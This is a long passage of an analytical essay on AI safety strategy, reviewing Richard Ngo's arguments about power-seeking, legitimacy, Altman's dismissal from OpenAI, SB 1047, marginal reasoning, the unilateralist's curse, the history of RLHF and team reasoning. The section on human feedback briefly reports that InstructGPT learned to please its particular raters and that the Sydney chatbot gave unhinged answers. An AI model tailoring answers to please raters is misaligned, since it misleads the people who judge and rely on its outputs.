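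Ngo advises people to make contributions that improve the odds if the wider world cooperates. The only exception is the president of the United States, "and maybe not even then". A researcher who wants a guarantee might look for a position from which to veto every dangerous release. Under Ngo's advice, the researcher might instead develop a good test for dangerous abilities and publish it for companies, regulators and insurers to use. The test will achieve nothing if they ignore it, but nobody has much reason to fight it, and its value grows as more people begin to worry.

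In the discussion that followed, Ngo suggested designing policies that would be useless in perhaps 20% of the scenarios their authors fear, or that would leave 20% of the work to others. He thought that covering the last 20% would provoke disproportionate opposition. Suppose a complete plan has a 30% chance of adoption, while a plan that covers 80% of the danger has a 60% chance. The complete plan then averts 30% of the danger on average, and the partial plan averts 48%. The partial plan is better as long as its chance of adoption is above 37.5%.

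His example was open-source AI. He argued that people who mainly expect disaster to come from large companies or governments should more or less ignore open-source models, since volunteer hackers are unlikely to build the first dangerous system. A reader objected that the largest supplier of open models was Meta, whose latest model already rivalled the best in the world. This is a fair objection to his example, because ignoring open-source models would then exempt one of the large companies. The general advice still holds, but it depends on knowing which 20% to leave out.

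### Legitimacy and competence

The essay proposes two remedies. One is to work more on legitimacy, for example by informing the public and creating mechanisms that stop power from becoming too concentrated, even after AGI arrives. The other is to prioritize competence. AI's risks will become harder to ignore as it advances, so whether decision-makers already worry about them matters less than whether they can respond sensibly to confusing and stressful events.

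Ngo does not spell out what either remedy would mean in practice, but his list of power-seeking activities suggests some answers. A funder who cared about legitimacy might pay for public education and for independent watchdogs, including ones that could criticise the funder's own grantees, and might encourage those grantees to find other donors. Advocates would write bills that give authority to bodies they don't expect to staff, and that let courts or elected officials overrule those bodies. Organisations would publish whom they appoint to influential posts and why.

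Prioritising competence over agreement about AI risk would mostly change who gets hired. An organisation that helps place advisers in government might choose candidates who have handled a crisis well, rather than favouring those who already fear extinction from AI. Funders could support capable public institutions that have no particular view of AI risk. Policy workers could help officials of every party practise responding to an AI accident without first asking them to agree on how likely one is.

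Ngo described his remedies as ways to pursue one's goals with less power, not cleverer ways to gain it. The drawback is that safety actors who follow them will try less hard to get their own candidate into office, and will find it harder to carry out their ideas when others disagree.

Some readers thought this approach gave up too much. One doubted that broadly competent leaders would be enough, and expected that the world would need to put people with a rare combination of views and abilities in power, though under strict limits. Ngo replied that very pessimistic people tend to overrate strategies that require power, because this is an easy mistake for humans to make. The reader answered that the pessimism came from a model of the situation, not from a desire for power, and neither of them could settle that disagreement by argument.

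Lukas Gloor argued more narrowly that failing to take AI risk seriously is by now some evidence of incompetence. Ngo partly agreed, but thought that people who do take it seriously are often good at abstract thinking and bad at acting in complicated, fast-moving situations. If so, a government office that hired only from the AI safety community might understand the danger and still respond badly to it.

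### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Ngo's examples show that safety actors have met resistance, but not that their pursuit of power caused it. People also resist a plan when they stand to lose money or a job, or think it is a bad one. To separate these causes, it helps to ask whether the same people would have resisted the same act by someone they didn't suspect of wanting power.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders who held no shares: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Their board ran the nonprofit that governed the whole company, so they formally had the final say. But on 21 November the company decided to take Altman back, and McCauley,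 Toner and Sutskever lost their seats. Most of the workforce and Microsoft, a close business partner, had supported his return, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

Some of Altman's defenders may have described his dismissal as a seizure of power from the start. McCauley testified in 2026 that the board had heard reports of Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her testimony is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute, and it doesn't show how many employees believed the claim. She gave it in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost (Tabios, 2026).

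The evidence for ordinary interests is stronger. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had offered to set up an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any staff who left. According to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*, he wanted to prevent OpenAI from collapsing and taking Microsoft's large investments with it. Sutskever's change of mind is even stronger evidence. He had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", then signed a letter asking for his return. Fortune (2026) reports that he signed it to try to save the company from destruction. Fear of a power-hungry board can hardly explain this, because he was on the board. Employees and investors would probably also have fought an ordinary company board that dismissed a popular chief executive without warning.

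The directors may not have been acting as safety advocates. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that a loss of trust, not concern about product safety or the speed of development, led to Altman's dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. The summary deserves some caution because a committee of the new board released it while declaring its full confidence in Altman.

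Later testimony suggests that the dispute over trust was also about oversight. Fortune reports that Toner described Altman's resistance to the board's supervision as part of a pattern. McCauley said the directors had doubted whether they could really oversee the business just as the safety stakes were about to rise. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

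So the case only weakly supports the claim that people resist power-seeking as such. It better supports Ngo's remedy, because the directors had legal authority but lacked legitimacy. WilmerHale found that they had hurried, had not warned the people most affected and had not let Altman answer their concerns. The directors did not expect their decision to destabilise the company. More consultation might have won them some allies, but it would have given Altman time to organise against them.

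### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's proposal to regulate frontier AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The dispute was plainly about AI safety, and some opponents openly objected to the people behind the bill. Dean W. Ball, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, presented Wiener as defending the effective altruists' position and complained that "unelected bureaucrats" would write vague safety guidelines.

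*In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes opponents who hardly cared what the bill contained. They feared that people who worry about catastrophe would destroy the whole industry once they gained any place in lawmaking. This is almost exactly the reaction Ngo predicts, though Aaronson supported the bill and had some reason to make its opponents sound unreasonable.

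Many objections, however, would have applied to the bill whoever had written it. Ball also argued that developers would become liable for serious crimes that other people committed with their models, which would make it riskier to release powerful models openly. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor. He argued that nobody can judge a blender's safety from its motor or build a motor that is impossible to misuse, so the law should regulate applications. After the veto, he wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that the bill was confusing and would have raised costs without improving safety.

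The bill's supporters had also done some of what Ngo recommends. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account by one of them, describes how a progressive nonprofit from outside AI safety joined the campaign. The nonprofit wanted the state to provide computing power for academics, and this demand was combined with the safety demands in a single bill. Elon Musk also endorsed the bill, which made it harder for critics to portray it as an attack on progress by interfering Democrats. The bill still failed, but it might not have reached the governor's desk without a broad coalition.

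Suspicion seems to better explain why the fight over the bill was so hostile than why it happened. When Anthropic gave lukewarm support to an amended version, a hostile post about the company spread so widely that *E/acc Cancel Culture?*, written by an opponent of the bill, likened the reaction to a purge. Costs and liability can explain why a company would lobby against a law, but they explain less well why people would turn on another company for half-supporting it.

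Ngo thought that safety advocates' attacks on open-source AI had played a significant role in turning accelerationism from scattered anonymous accounts into an organised political force, and that SB 1047 had pushed some thoughtful libertarians in the same direction. He called this an own goal. A reader replied that people who want the fastest possible progress would eventually have clashed with safety advocates over any regulation that slowed it. When asked for more evidence, Ngo said he had none he could easily show and was relying on his contacts in both camps. Another reader, in a later review of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, thought that AI would divide American politics anyway as it became more prominent.

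He also feared that the backlash would produce a Trump administration strongly opposed to regulating AI. But in June 2026 the same administration ordered companies to submit new frontier models for review. The order fits another of his predictions from 2024, that governments and the public would want to regulate AI companies within a few years. Resistance to safety measures can apparently fade when the danger becomes easier to see, so safety actors have reason not to make too many enemies in the meantime.

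### Whose power?

Several readers found this advice strange coming from an OpenAI employee. The company was trying to build the most powerful technology in history, and much of the "power-seeking" on Ngo's list was attempts to restrain companies like it. One reader compared him to a tobacco company employee advising health campaigners. The advice might be sincere and useful, but the company would benefit if its critics had less influence.

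Ngo accepted that he should have named his employer. He added to the essay that large companies, especially those building AGI, are also strongly power-seeking, and that this is a big reason why society distrusts them. He had focused on the safety community because people already took the companies' ambitions for granted. This answers the charge of unfairness, but the companies kept growing despite plenty of distrust, which is a problem for his argument. Resistance evidently makes power harder to gain but doesn't always prevent it, and a company with billions of dollars can withstand more resistance than a charity can.

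Others denied that the community was a single group seeking power together. A defender of Lightcone, a small organisation in Berkeley, pointed out that it could not receive money through Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, and said that parts of the community were working against each other. Ngo agreed that Lightcone was among the least power-seeking groups in the field, but he compared these divisions to those between Protestant churches, which seem much larger to members than to everyone else.

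Ngo gave a similar answer to MIRI's defenders, who said that it had only meant to draw up a blueprint for a pivotal act that somebody else would carry out. He thought this made little difference to how outsiders would react, since they couldn't verify what anyone intended to do with so much power. MIRI alarmed fewer people than it might have because its plans were too strange for most people to recognise as a bid for power, though some did call it a cult.

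The most practical worry was that calls for cooperation could be used to silence people. A campaigner who follows them might support only policies that AI companies are already comfortable with. Ngo insisted that he was pointing out a drawback of seeking power, not forbidding it, and he recommended informing the public. But a cautious organisation could easily remember only the drawback. His remedy of legitimacy offers some protection, because rules that stop power from becoming too concentrated would restrict OpenAI at least as much as its critics.

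## How judging only one's own effect can mislead a whole group

A group can work against its own aims even when nobody is seeking power. *Marginal reasoning* means judging an act by the difference it makes, taking everyone else's behaviour as fixed. This is often sensible. Someone deciding whether to give blood needn't worry about what would happen if the whole city turned up at the clinic, because it won't. But people who work on AI safety often have similar training, read the same arguments and face the same choices at about the same time. If one of them finds an argument persuasive, many others probably will too.

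### Twenty researchers with the same idea

Suppose that safety researchers are each deciding whether to join a frontier AI company. The first to join takes the most useful work, the next takes the most useful work that remains, and so on. With invented numbers, the nth researcher adds 10/n units of safety through this work, but also helps the company move faster, which reduces safety by 2 units.

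| Researchers who join | Safety added by the last one | Net effect of the last one | Net effect of them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +8 | +8 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | +12.8 |
| 10 | 1 | −1 | +9.3 |
| 20 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −4.0 |

A researcher who reasons as if they were the first expects to do 8 units of good. If twenty people reason this way, they expect to do 160 units in total but actually produce about −4.

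Marginal reasoning would work here if the researchers joined one at a time and knew how many had gone before. They would stop at the fifth, who adds nothing overall. It fails because they decide at the same time or can't tell how much of the useful work the others have already done.

People can also go wrong when they know exactly what everyone else will do. Say a company needs one engineer to build a dangerous product and has twenty qualified applicants. Each can truthfully say that refusing the job would change nothing, because somebody else would take it. But if all twenty refused, the company couldn't build the product. The excuse is also easy to apply selectively. An applicant who says somebody else would have done the harm should say the same about any good they hope to do in the job.

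### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people share a goal and any one of them can act for all of them.

Suppose ten groups each have a copy of a powerful AI model that would be dangerous to publish. Each group decides independently whether to publish it, and each has only a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one group publishes it. One release is enough to do the damage, so the most optimistic group decides the outcome, however sensible the other nine are.

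The same thing can happen with vetoes. If any of ten bodies can block a useful safety measure, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the measure has only a 35% chance of going ahead.

The paper's simplest remedy is for the groups to talk and pool their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't, each can adjust its judgement by considering what the others' decisions not to act suggest about their evidence. Suppose a group initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and every group judges correctly 90% of the time. If the group's own test finds the model safe, the odds are 9 to 1 that it is safe. If the group then learns that two others tested the model and found it dangerous, the odds become 9 to 1 that it is dangerous.

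The remaining remedy is to defer to a majority vote or an institution, even while believing that the others are wrong. Requiring two of the ten groups to agree before anyone publishes would cut the risk from 65% to 26%, and requiring three would cut it to 7%. These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty test, they will all make the same mistake, and no voting rule will prevent it.

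Bostrom and colleagues call the general idea a principle of conformity. Its drawback is that the one person who disagrees is sometimes right. It also doesn't help the twenty researchers if they all agree that joining is a good idea.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Ngo believes that something like this happened to the people who worked on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. In *What just happened?* (2026), part of a series on the field's past decade, he says the field planned to advance alignment faster than *capabilities*, or what AI systems can do. Instead, he argues, its members did a great deal to advance capabilities, and each step came with an argument that it would help safety.

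Much of the story concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones people prefer. Around 2018, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike were each proposing ways for humans to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they justified work on human feedback as a first step towards this. The early experiments taught simple behaviours to agents in toy environments. Later ones applied the technique to language models, which led to OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions.

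Meanwhile Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was pushing the company to build much larger language models, arguing in part that safety research needed them. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. As Ngo understands it, Irving supported this plan and Christiano opposed it inside the company.

In 2021 John Schulman was leading work at OpenAI on WebGPT, which let a language model search the internet. Ngo, who joined the company that year, remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work, arguing roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. ChatGPT came directly out of WebGPT, and someone on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Its launch in November 2022 brought many billions of dollars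 into AI.

Irving had by then moved to DeepMind, where he helped persuade colleagues that language models mattered. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, the company's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from human feedback. Demis Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo thinks Sparrow was important for Gemini, the company's later family of models.

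Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Its first paper described training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless as a direct way to work on alignment. Ngo points out that Anthropic had to invent the assistant before aligning it, and that the assistant was a forerunner of Claude, the company's main product.

Most of these events are on record, though Ngo's accounts of private conversations rest on his memory. The events show that people who worried about AI did important work on all three companies' chatbots, but not that chatbots would have arrived much later without those people.

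### Someone else would have done it

Ngo doesn't know how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, but expects they thought somebody else would release something similar if they didn't. The people most likely to do so were at DeepMind and Anthropic, and many of them were also working in the name of safety. So each group may have treated the others' progress as fixed, when it came partly from people making the same argument. Ngo calls this a colossal coordination failure.

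Anthropic reportedly had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it, for fear of speeding up the race. Ngo gives the company credit for this. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway, and one reader of *What just happened?* suspected that Anthropic had only given OpenAI the public's attention and the political influence that came with it. If so, Anthropic's restraint changed which company started the rush but did little to prevent it.

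The founding of the companies followed a similar pattern. In an email to Elon Musk proposing what became OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg had given talks about the dangers of AI. Amodei then helped OpenAI race ahead, and Ngo complains that Anthropic now presents that race as the problem it exists to solve.

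Each founder could be right to expect their company to be more careful than the existing ones. But each also added a competitor, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger. A founder who takes the race as fixed doesn't consider how the existing companies will respond to a new rival or who might copy the idea.

Funders can make this mistake too. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and received a seat on its board. The grant turned out to be more than a fifth of the roughly $133 million that OpenAI's backers reportedly donated. But it may have looked like a small addition to something that would happen anyway, because it was 3% of the $1 billion they had pledged.

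Even so, the grant may have been a reasonable gamble. A reply in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* doubted that anyone could have called it obviously bad in advance. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, markets indicated that he might well stay out. The commenter argued that if he had, the grant's effect on the company's governance would not look underwhelming.

### How much human feedback mattered

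Christiano has since defended his work on human feedback. According to Ngo, he argues that it wasn't very important to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI could have had much the same effect by training the model to imitate examples of good conversations.

Ngo answers with OpenAI's own results, in which raters preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion that had learned from examples. It seems odd to call human feedback unimportant if it could make up for a hundredfold difference in size. He also points to Sydney, the early Bing chatbot, which he says was not trained with human feedback and gave some unhinged answers.

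The comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, noted that InstructGPT had learned to please its particular raters. When a reader pressed the point, Ngo accepted that allowing for this could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". Even a large improvement in quality wouldn't settle the historical question, because nobody knows how much worse ChatGPT could have been and still caused a rush of investment.

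Sam Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, defended the work on scientific grounds. Researchers testing a complicated method of supervision, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, need to know how well a simple method does. Otherwise they might credit the debate with an improvement that came from the human ratings alone. This is a good reason to study human feedback, but less clearly a reason to build popular products with it.

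### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that avoiding human feedback would have created an *overhang*, unused potential that somebody could later exploit quickly. If developers neglect a useful technique for years while computers improve, the first to use it may make a sudden leap. It might be safer to make the progress now, in smaller steps.

A toy example shows the assumptions behind the argument. Suppose AI becomes risky at level 80 and extremely dangerous at level 100, and that researchers learn most about controlling it between those levels. Hardware improves by 10 levels a year. If developers start at once, AI keeps pace with the hardware, reaching level 80 after eight years and level 100 two years later. If everyone waits twelve years, hardware will already support level 120, and developers might catch up at 100 levels a year. AI would reach level 80 after 12.8 years and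 level 100 about ten weeks later.

Starting early therefore loses 4.8 years of preparation and gains 1.8 years in the useful range. This is worthwhile if a year of work with nearly dangerous systems is worth more than about 2.7 years of earlier preparation, which is quite plausible.

But early success might also attract money for hardware. If that money doubles the rate at which hardware improves, AI reaches level 80 after four years and spends one year in the useful range. Starting early then loses 8.8 years before the useful range and gains 0.8 years within it, so it is worthwhile only if a year in the useful range is worth at least eleven earlier ones.

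*What just happened?* makes a broader version of this objection. The overhang argument assumes that something else will limit progress later. But people in AI safety found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public awareness and visas for AI researchers, each assuming that some other limit would hold. Ngo writes that the "limiting factor" was whatever no safety person had yet decided to work on.

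Hardware looked like the firmest limit because chip factories take years to build. But AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and much of that money went into computing. Ngo also thinks the argument is hard to reconcile with the growing belief that AI might soon improve itself through better software alone, since it would then have plenty of unused hardware to exploit.

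One reader replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Its advocates did not deny that earlier work would bring dangerous AI sooner, but claimed that progress would be slower once AI reached any given level, because fewer chips would exist by then. This would still be true if AI were improving its own software. The reply makes the argument coherent, but the same reader accepted that impressive demonstrations can attract investment in hardware and so undermine it. Judging the argument requires an estimate of how strong that effect is, and its advocates seem to have offered few.

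Altman's use of the argument shows that a person can make it without committing to much. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a dangerous surplus of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would increase the surplus. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may have changed his mind, but anyone who sincerely feared a surplus of chips would have owed people an explanation.

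### What the history says about motives

Ngo thinks many of these arguments were rationalisations. People wanted to do important work near money, prestige and power, and found reasons why it would also make AI safer. He says this was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Once there, he avoided thinking cynically about powerful colleagues, and he voted down a critical forum post because he was afraid of alienating the company.

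The best evidence for Ngo's reading is that some of the arguments conflict. At DeepMind, several people defended language models as a safer path than reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by pursuing rewards. But researchers at all three companies then added reinforcement learning to their language models. He sees this as strong evidence of insincerity, though people who thought language models were safer might also have thought a limited amount of reinforcement learning did little harm.

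Inferring motives from outcomes is much harder, as one of Ngo's own mistakes shows. He had criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back a paper on *scaling laws*, which showed how predictably language models improve with size and computing power. Readers replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one said a well-placed source had told them Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had based his claim on Amodei leading the team, and he retracted it.

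Ngo also softened his position on Christiano. A reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was not enthusiastic about OpenAI, had praised a follow-up paper on human feedback, mainly because it measured how far developers could push the method before it broke down. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking the work had been "a reasonable bet at the time". Another reader observed that Christiano and a colleague, Jacob Hilton, had left OpenAI for a small organisation that does theoretical research, which people seeking prestige don't usually do. Ngo replied that several years at a famous company may already provide most of the prestige a person wants.

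That reply may be true, but it makes his theory harder to test, since both staying and leaving now fit it. The theory matters less to the case against marginal reasoning than Ngo suggests, because the twenty researchers in the earlier example would do harm even if they were all sincere. Self-interest mainly explains why researchers might be slow to notice the harm.

### Was it just ordinary failure?

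Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because judging that would take the sort of large calculation he distrusts. His claim is about *pessimization*, his word for pushing the world away from one's own stated goal. He thinks nobody should entrust great power to people who tend to do this, or trust a community that doesn't hold them to account.

*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a response to Ngo's earlier writing on pessimization, argues that the word explains nothing. Activists often lose because they work on hard problems against powerful opponents. Sometimes they make a mistake that outweighs all their good work, and sometimes opportunists adopt their cause. In hindsight, people blame them for the disaster because they were close to it. The essay argues that critics should compare a movement with whatever would have taken its place, not with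 a version of itself that made no mistakes. By that measure, it rates the AI safety community highly, because the community's most likely replacement was optimists who would barely have noticed the danger.

The essay also warns that people who have never attempted anything could use the word to sneer at those who tried and failed. Ngo agreed that this was a real danger. He said he hoped to describe the mechanisms of pessimization more precisely, and that failing to do so should count against the concept.

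Readers who replied to *What just happened?* disagreed in a similar way about which comparison to make. One thought "pessimizing" a goal should mean leaving it worse off than if one had done nothing. Another compared the community with a nearby alternative in which its members had refused to do capabilities work. The community could easily have done better than if it had done nothing, but much worse than in that alternative. Ngo needs only the second comparison to show that the community made mistakes, but the word "pessimization" suggests the first.

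Some readers doubted that there was any avoidable mistake. One thought that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially when AI was weak, and that drawing attention to very powerful AI was bound to make some people want to build it. On this view, the fact that capabilities advanced more than alignment is weak evidence of a mistake unless somebody can point to a realistic strategy that would have done better. Refusing to help build chatbots was presumably an option, but Google, Facebook and others would have carried on, and nobody knows how much delay it would have caused.

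Wei Dai's gloomier explanation was that people are bad at strategy and philosophy in general. Ngo had praised the early rationalists for their clear thinking, and Wei Dai reminded him that MIRI's early plan was to build Friendly AI itself, perhaps with a single philosopher on the team. That plan had nothing to do with marginal effects or flattering big companies. Ngo objected that such broad scepticism didn't address his specific criticisms. He is right, but it does raise doubts about his remedy, since people who are bad at strategy may not become good at it by planning for a larger group.

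Marks accepted more of the criticism than most. He said that in Christiano's place he would have made the same choices, and that if those choices had made things worse, he should change his own. But he wasn't convinced they had. AI systems could have turned out far harder to monitor, for example if they hadn't produced readable text that roughly follows their reasoning. Ngo thought it was mostly luck that they didn't. Neither offered an overall estimate, and Ngo doubts anyone can produce a reliable one.

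### Choosing for a wider group

Ngo suggests relying less on estimates of one's marginal effect, since nobody can calculate it reliably. He compares arguments about marginal effect to a plan to profit from a stock market bubble by selling just before it bursts. The plan depends on what other investors do, many of them have the same plan, and everyone who follows it makes the bubble bigger.

Instead, he recommends that people assume they are choosing on behalf of a much wider group than themselves. This comes close to team reasoning, in which people ask what they should do together and then do their part. In the earlier example, each researcher would ask what all twenty should do, rather than whether they would do good by joining. It would be best for four or five to join. If they can't talk to one another, each could decide at random, with a one in five chance of joining. On average four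 would join, and the expected result would be about +12 instead of −4.

Ngo offers several reasons for this assumption. People who try to shape a field set its norms whether they mean to or not, and others will copy them. People who think alike will tend to reach the same decision even if they never speak. Someone who was right about AI early may be right about other things, so their work may matter more than they expect. He also appeals to Immanuel Kant's idea that people should act only on principles that everyone could follow.

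His remaining reason is that underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it, and the example supports this. A researcher who overestimates it, by drawing lots when nobody else is thinking of joining, has an 80% chance of wasting an opportunity worth 8 units, for an average loss of 6.4. If twenty researchers underestimate it, by all acting as though they were alone, they lose about 16 units compared with drawing lots. Different numbers could reverse this result.

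The implications of Ngo's principle depend largely on who belongs to the group and what choices it has. Ngo expects that people who follow the principle will rarely join companies they consider unethical in order to reduce the harm, or justify racing because they are "the good guys". But one reader imagined that if everyone who worries about AI refused to work on capabilities, people who had never thought about the danger would build it anyway. Another reader noticed that this argument used Ngo's own principle to reach the opposite conclusion. The principle rules out special pleading, but it doesn't determine which general policy is best.

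It can also hurt a group that follows it alone. Jan Kulveit, of a small research group in Prague, said that in early 2023 his colleagues had seen several promising ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to work through problems. They neither published nor pursued these ideas. He argued that nobody gives a group credit for steps it chose not to take, and his group struggled to keep staff and raise money, though its funding improved in 2026. If the careful groups shrink while the others grow, the others will end up setting the field's direction. Ngo hopes that small communities can learn to reward restraint, but it would be hard to know whom to reward, since anyone can claim to have held back a promising idea.

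In the comments, Ngo went further and proposed that people by default treat any appeal to hard-to-judge counterfactuals as a rationalisation, unless the speaker had shown great integrity. A critic preferred a community in which people honestly tried to work out what would happen, even if they sometimes fooled themselves. The critic has a point, because Ngo's rule could exclude good arguments along with bad ones, and somebody would have to decide who had enough integrity to be heard.

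### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

Ngo's other proposal is easier to apply. He wants people who make complicated decisions to state publicly the beliefs those decisions depend on. He also wants them to admit it if events prove those beliefs wrong, and to say so if their reasons change. He thinks individuals should do this in their own names, because a group statement makes it easy for everyone to avoid responsibility.

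Ngo gives Anthropic as an example. He says that if Amodei had publicly discussed the intention to keep the company from advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when it began to do so. As it was, he writes, no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the change.

Marks applies a test of this kind to his own work by asking whether he would be glad for every AI company to have it. A yes would suggest that he isn't mainly trying to help Anthropic win. He added that he had recently been publishing less, partly because some of the work involved company secrets or made models more commercially valuable, and called this "maybe a bad sign".

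A stated belief is useful only if others can tell when events contradict it. Ngo gives an example from his own work, the belief that research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and is carried out by people of high integrity. He invites readers to hold him to this, but they might argue for years about whether he had lived up to it. They could settle much sooner whether a company had kept a promise not to release a model more capable than its competitors' best.

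## Doing good as a member of a team with humanity

People who choose on behalf of a wider group have to decide whom it includes, and Ngo (2025) suggests that it could include everybody. In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, the transcript of a talk to effective altruists in Boston, he asks his audience to do more than choose a goal and pursue it as hard as they can. He wants them to think of themselves as "on a team in some sense with the rest of humanity". He compares the AI safety community to first responders, who are very important but would make a mess of things if they tried to do the whole job themselves.

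It's an open question in what sense humanity is a team. Humanity has no leader, has never deliberated as a group and doesn't agree about AI. Economists and philosophers have worked out fairly precisely what it means for two people to act as a team, but it's less clear how much of this applies to eight billion people.

### Thin and rich conceptions of doing good

On a thin conception, doing good means producing as much value as possible per unit of effort, so telling the truth or keeping a promise matters only if it increases the total. Ngo asks for a "rich conception" but doesn't say what it would include. Such a conception could also count honesty, not letting down people who rely on you, doing a fair share of the work, giving others a say in what affects them, and succeeding together.

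Suppose a few experts could either write a safety test for AI models in a month and persuade a minister to impose it, or spend a year writing it with developers, regulators and the people it will affect. On the thin conception, the extra eleven months are a delay, justified only if they make the test better or more likely to last. On the rich conception, it is also good in itself that people had a say, though that may not be enough to justify the delay.

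The philosopher Alice Crary thinks effective altruism's conception of doing good is far too thin. In *Debate about Effective Altruism*, Crary (2024) argues that effective altruism fails so badly that people should abandon it. She says that when effective altruists claim to rely on reason and evidence, they mean something much more technical than the common-sense meaning. They use randomised trials, or something similar, to find cheap programmes whose benefits look largest by the measures of welfare economics. *Solidarity Over Charity*, a paper in the same spirit, recommends mutual aid instead, and argues that people who feel obliged to do the most good often end up claiming that it is wrong to help those nearest to them.

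Defenders of effective altruism have an answer to critics who say it neglects political change. Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, attributes this answer to the philosopher Brian Berkey. Effective altruists' principles already require them to pursue political change if it is the best way to improve the world, and if it isn't, they see no reason to regret leaving it alone. So the critics have at most found a mistake in how people apply the principles.

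Crary's complaint about trials also fits AI safety badly, since nobody can run a randomised trial on human extinction. Ngo describes a period when funders practised "hits-based giving", backing many long shots in the hope of a few enormous successes. This is far less cautious than relying on trials, but it is still a limited way of doing good, because a funder can gamble on long shots without asking whether anyone else wants to take the risk.

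### How a team reasons

The game Hi-Lo shows most simply how reasoning as a team differs from reasoning alone. Ana and Ben each choose A or B without talking. They get 10 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. (The economist Michael Bacharach used prizes of £100 and £1, according to the lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?*) Two safety institutes might be in this position if they can compare results only by using the same test, and one of the two available tests is much better.

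Almost everybody chooses A, but it is surprisingly hard to say why they should. Suppose Ana asks, "What should I do?" If p is the chance that Ben will choose A, then A is worth 10p to her and B is worth 1 − p, so she should choose A if p is above 1/11, or about 9%. That threshold is low, but she still needs some reason to think p is above it. Ben will choose A if he is more than about 9% confident that Ana will, and his confidence depends on what he thinks Ana expects of him. If each expected the other to choose B, each would be right to choose B under the rule "do your best given what the other person will do", even though both would be better off if they both chose A.

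Ana could assume that Ben is equally likely to choose A or B. Then A is worth 5 on average and B is worth 0.5, so she picks A. But if Ben reasons the same way, he is certain to choose A, which contradicts her assumption. Bacharach and others have called the argument self-defeating for this reason. Hayward thinks Ana can avoid the contradiction by never asking how Ben reasons, but this means treating Ben as a chance event and only herself as a person who thinks.

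*Team reasoning* starts from a different question, "What should we do?" Ana ranks the four combinations of choices that she and Ben could make. The best is for both to choose A, so she does her part by choosing A. She can tell which combination is best without predicting what Ben will do, but she has to believe that he is asking the same question. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) says that standard game theory cannot explain why people select the outcome that is best for everyone, even in games like this one where their interests coincide.

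Team reasoning differs from kindness. Ana and Ben would still have the same problem if they cared about each other as much as about themselves, because their interests already match perfectly and they lack a way of choosing together.

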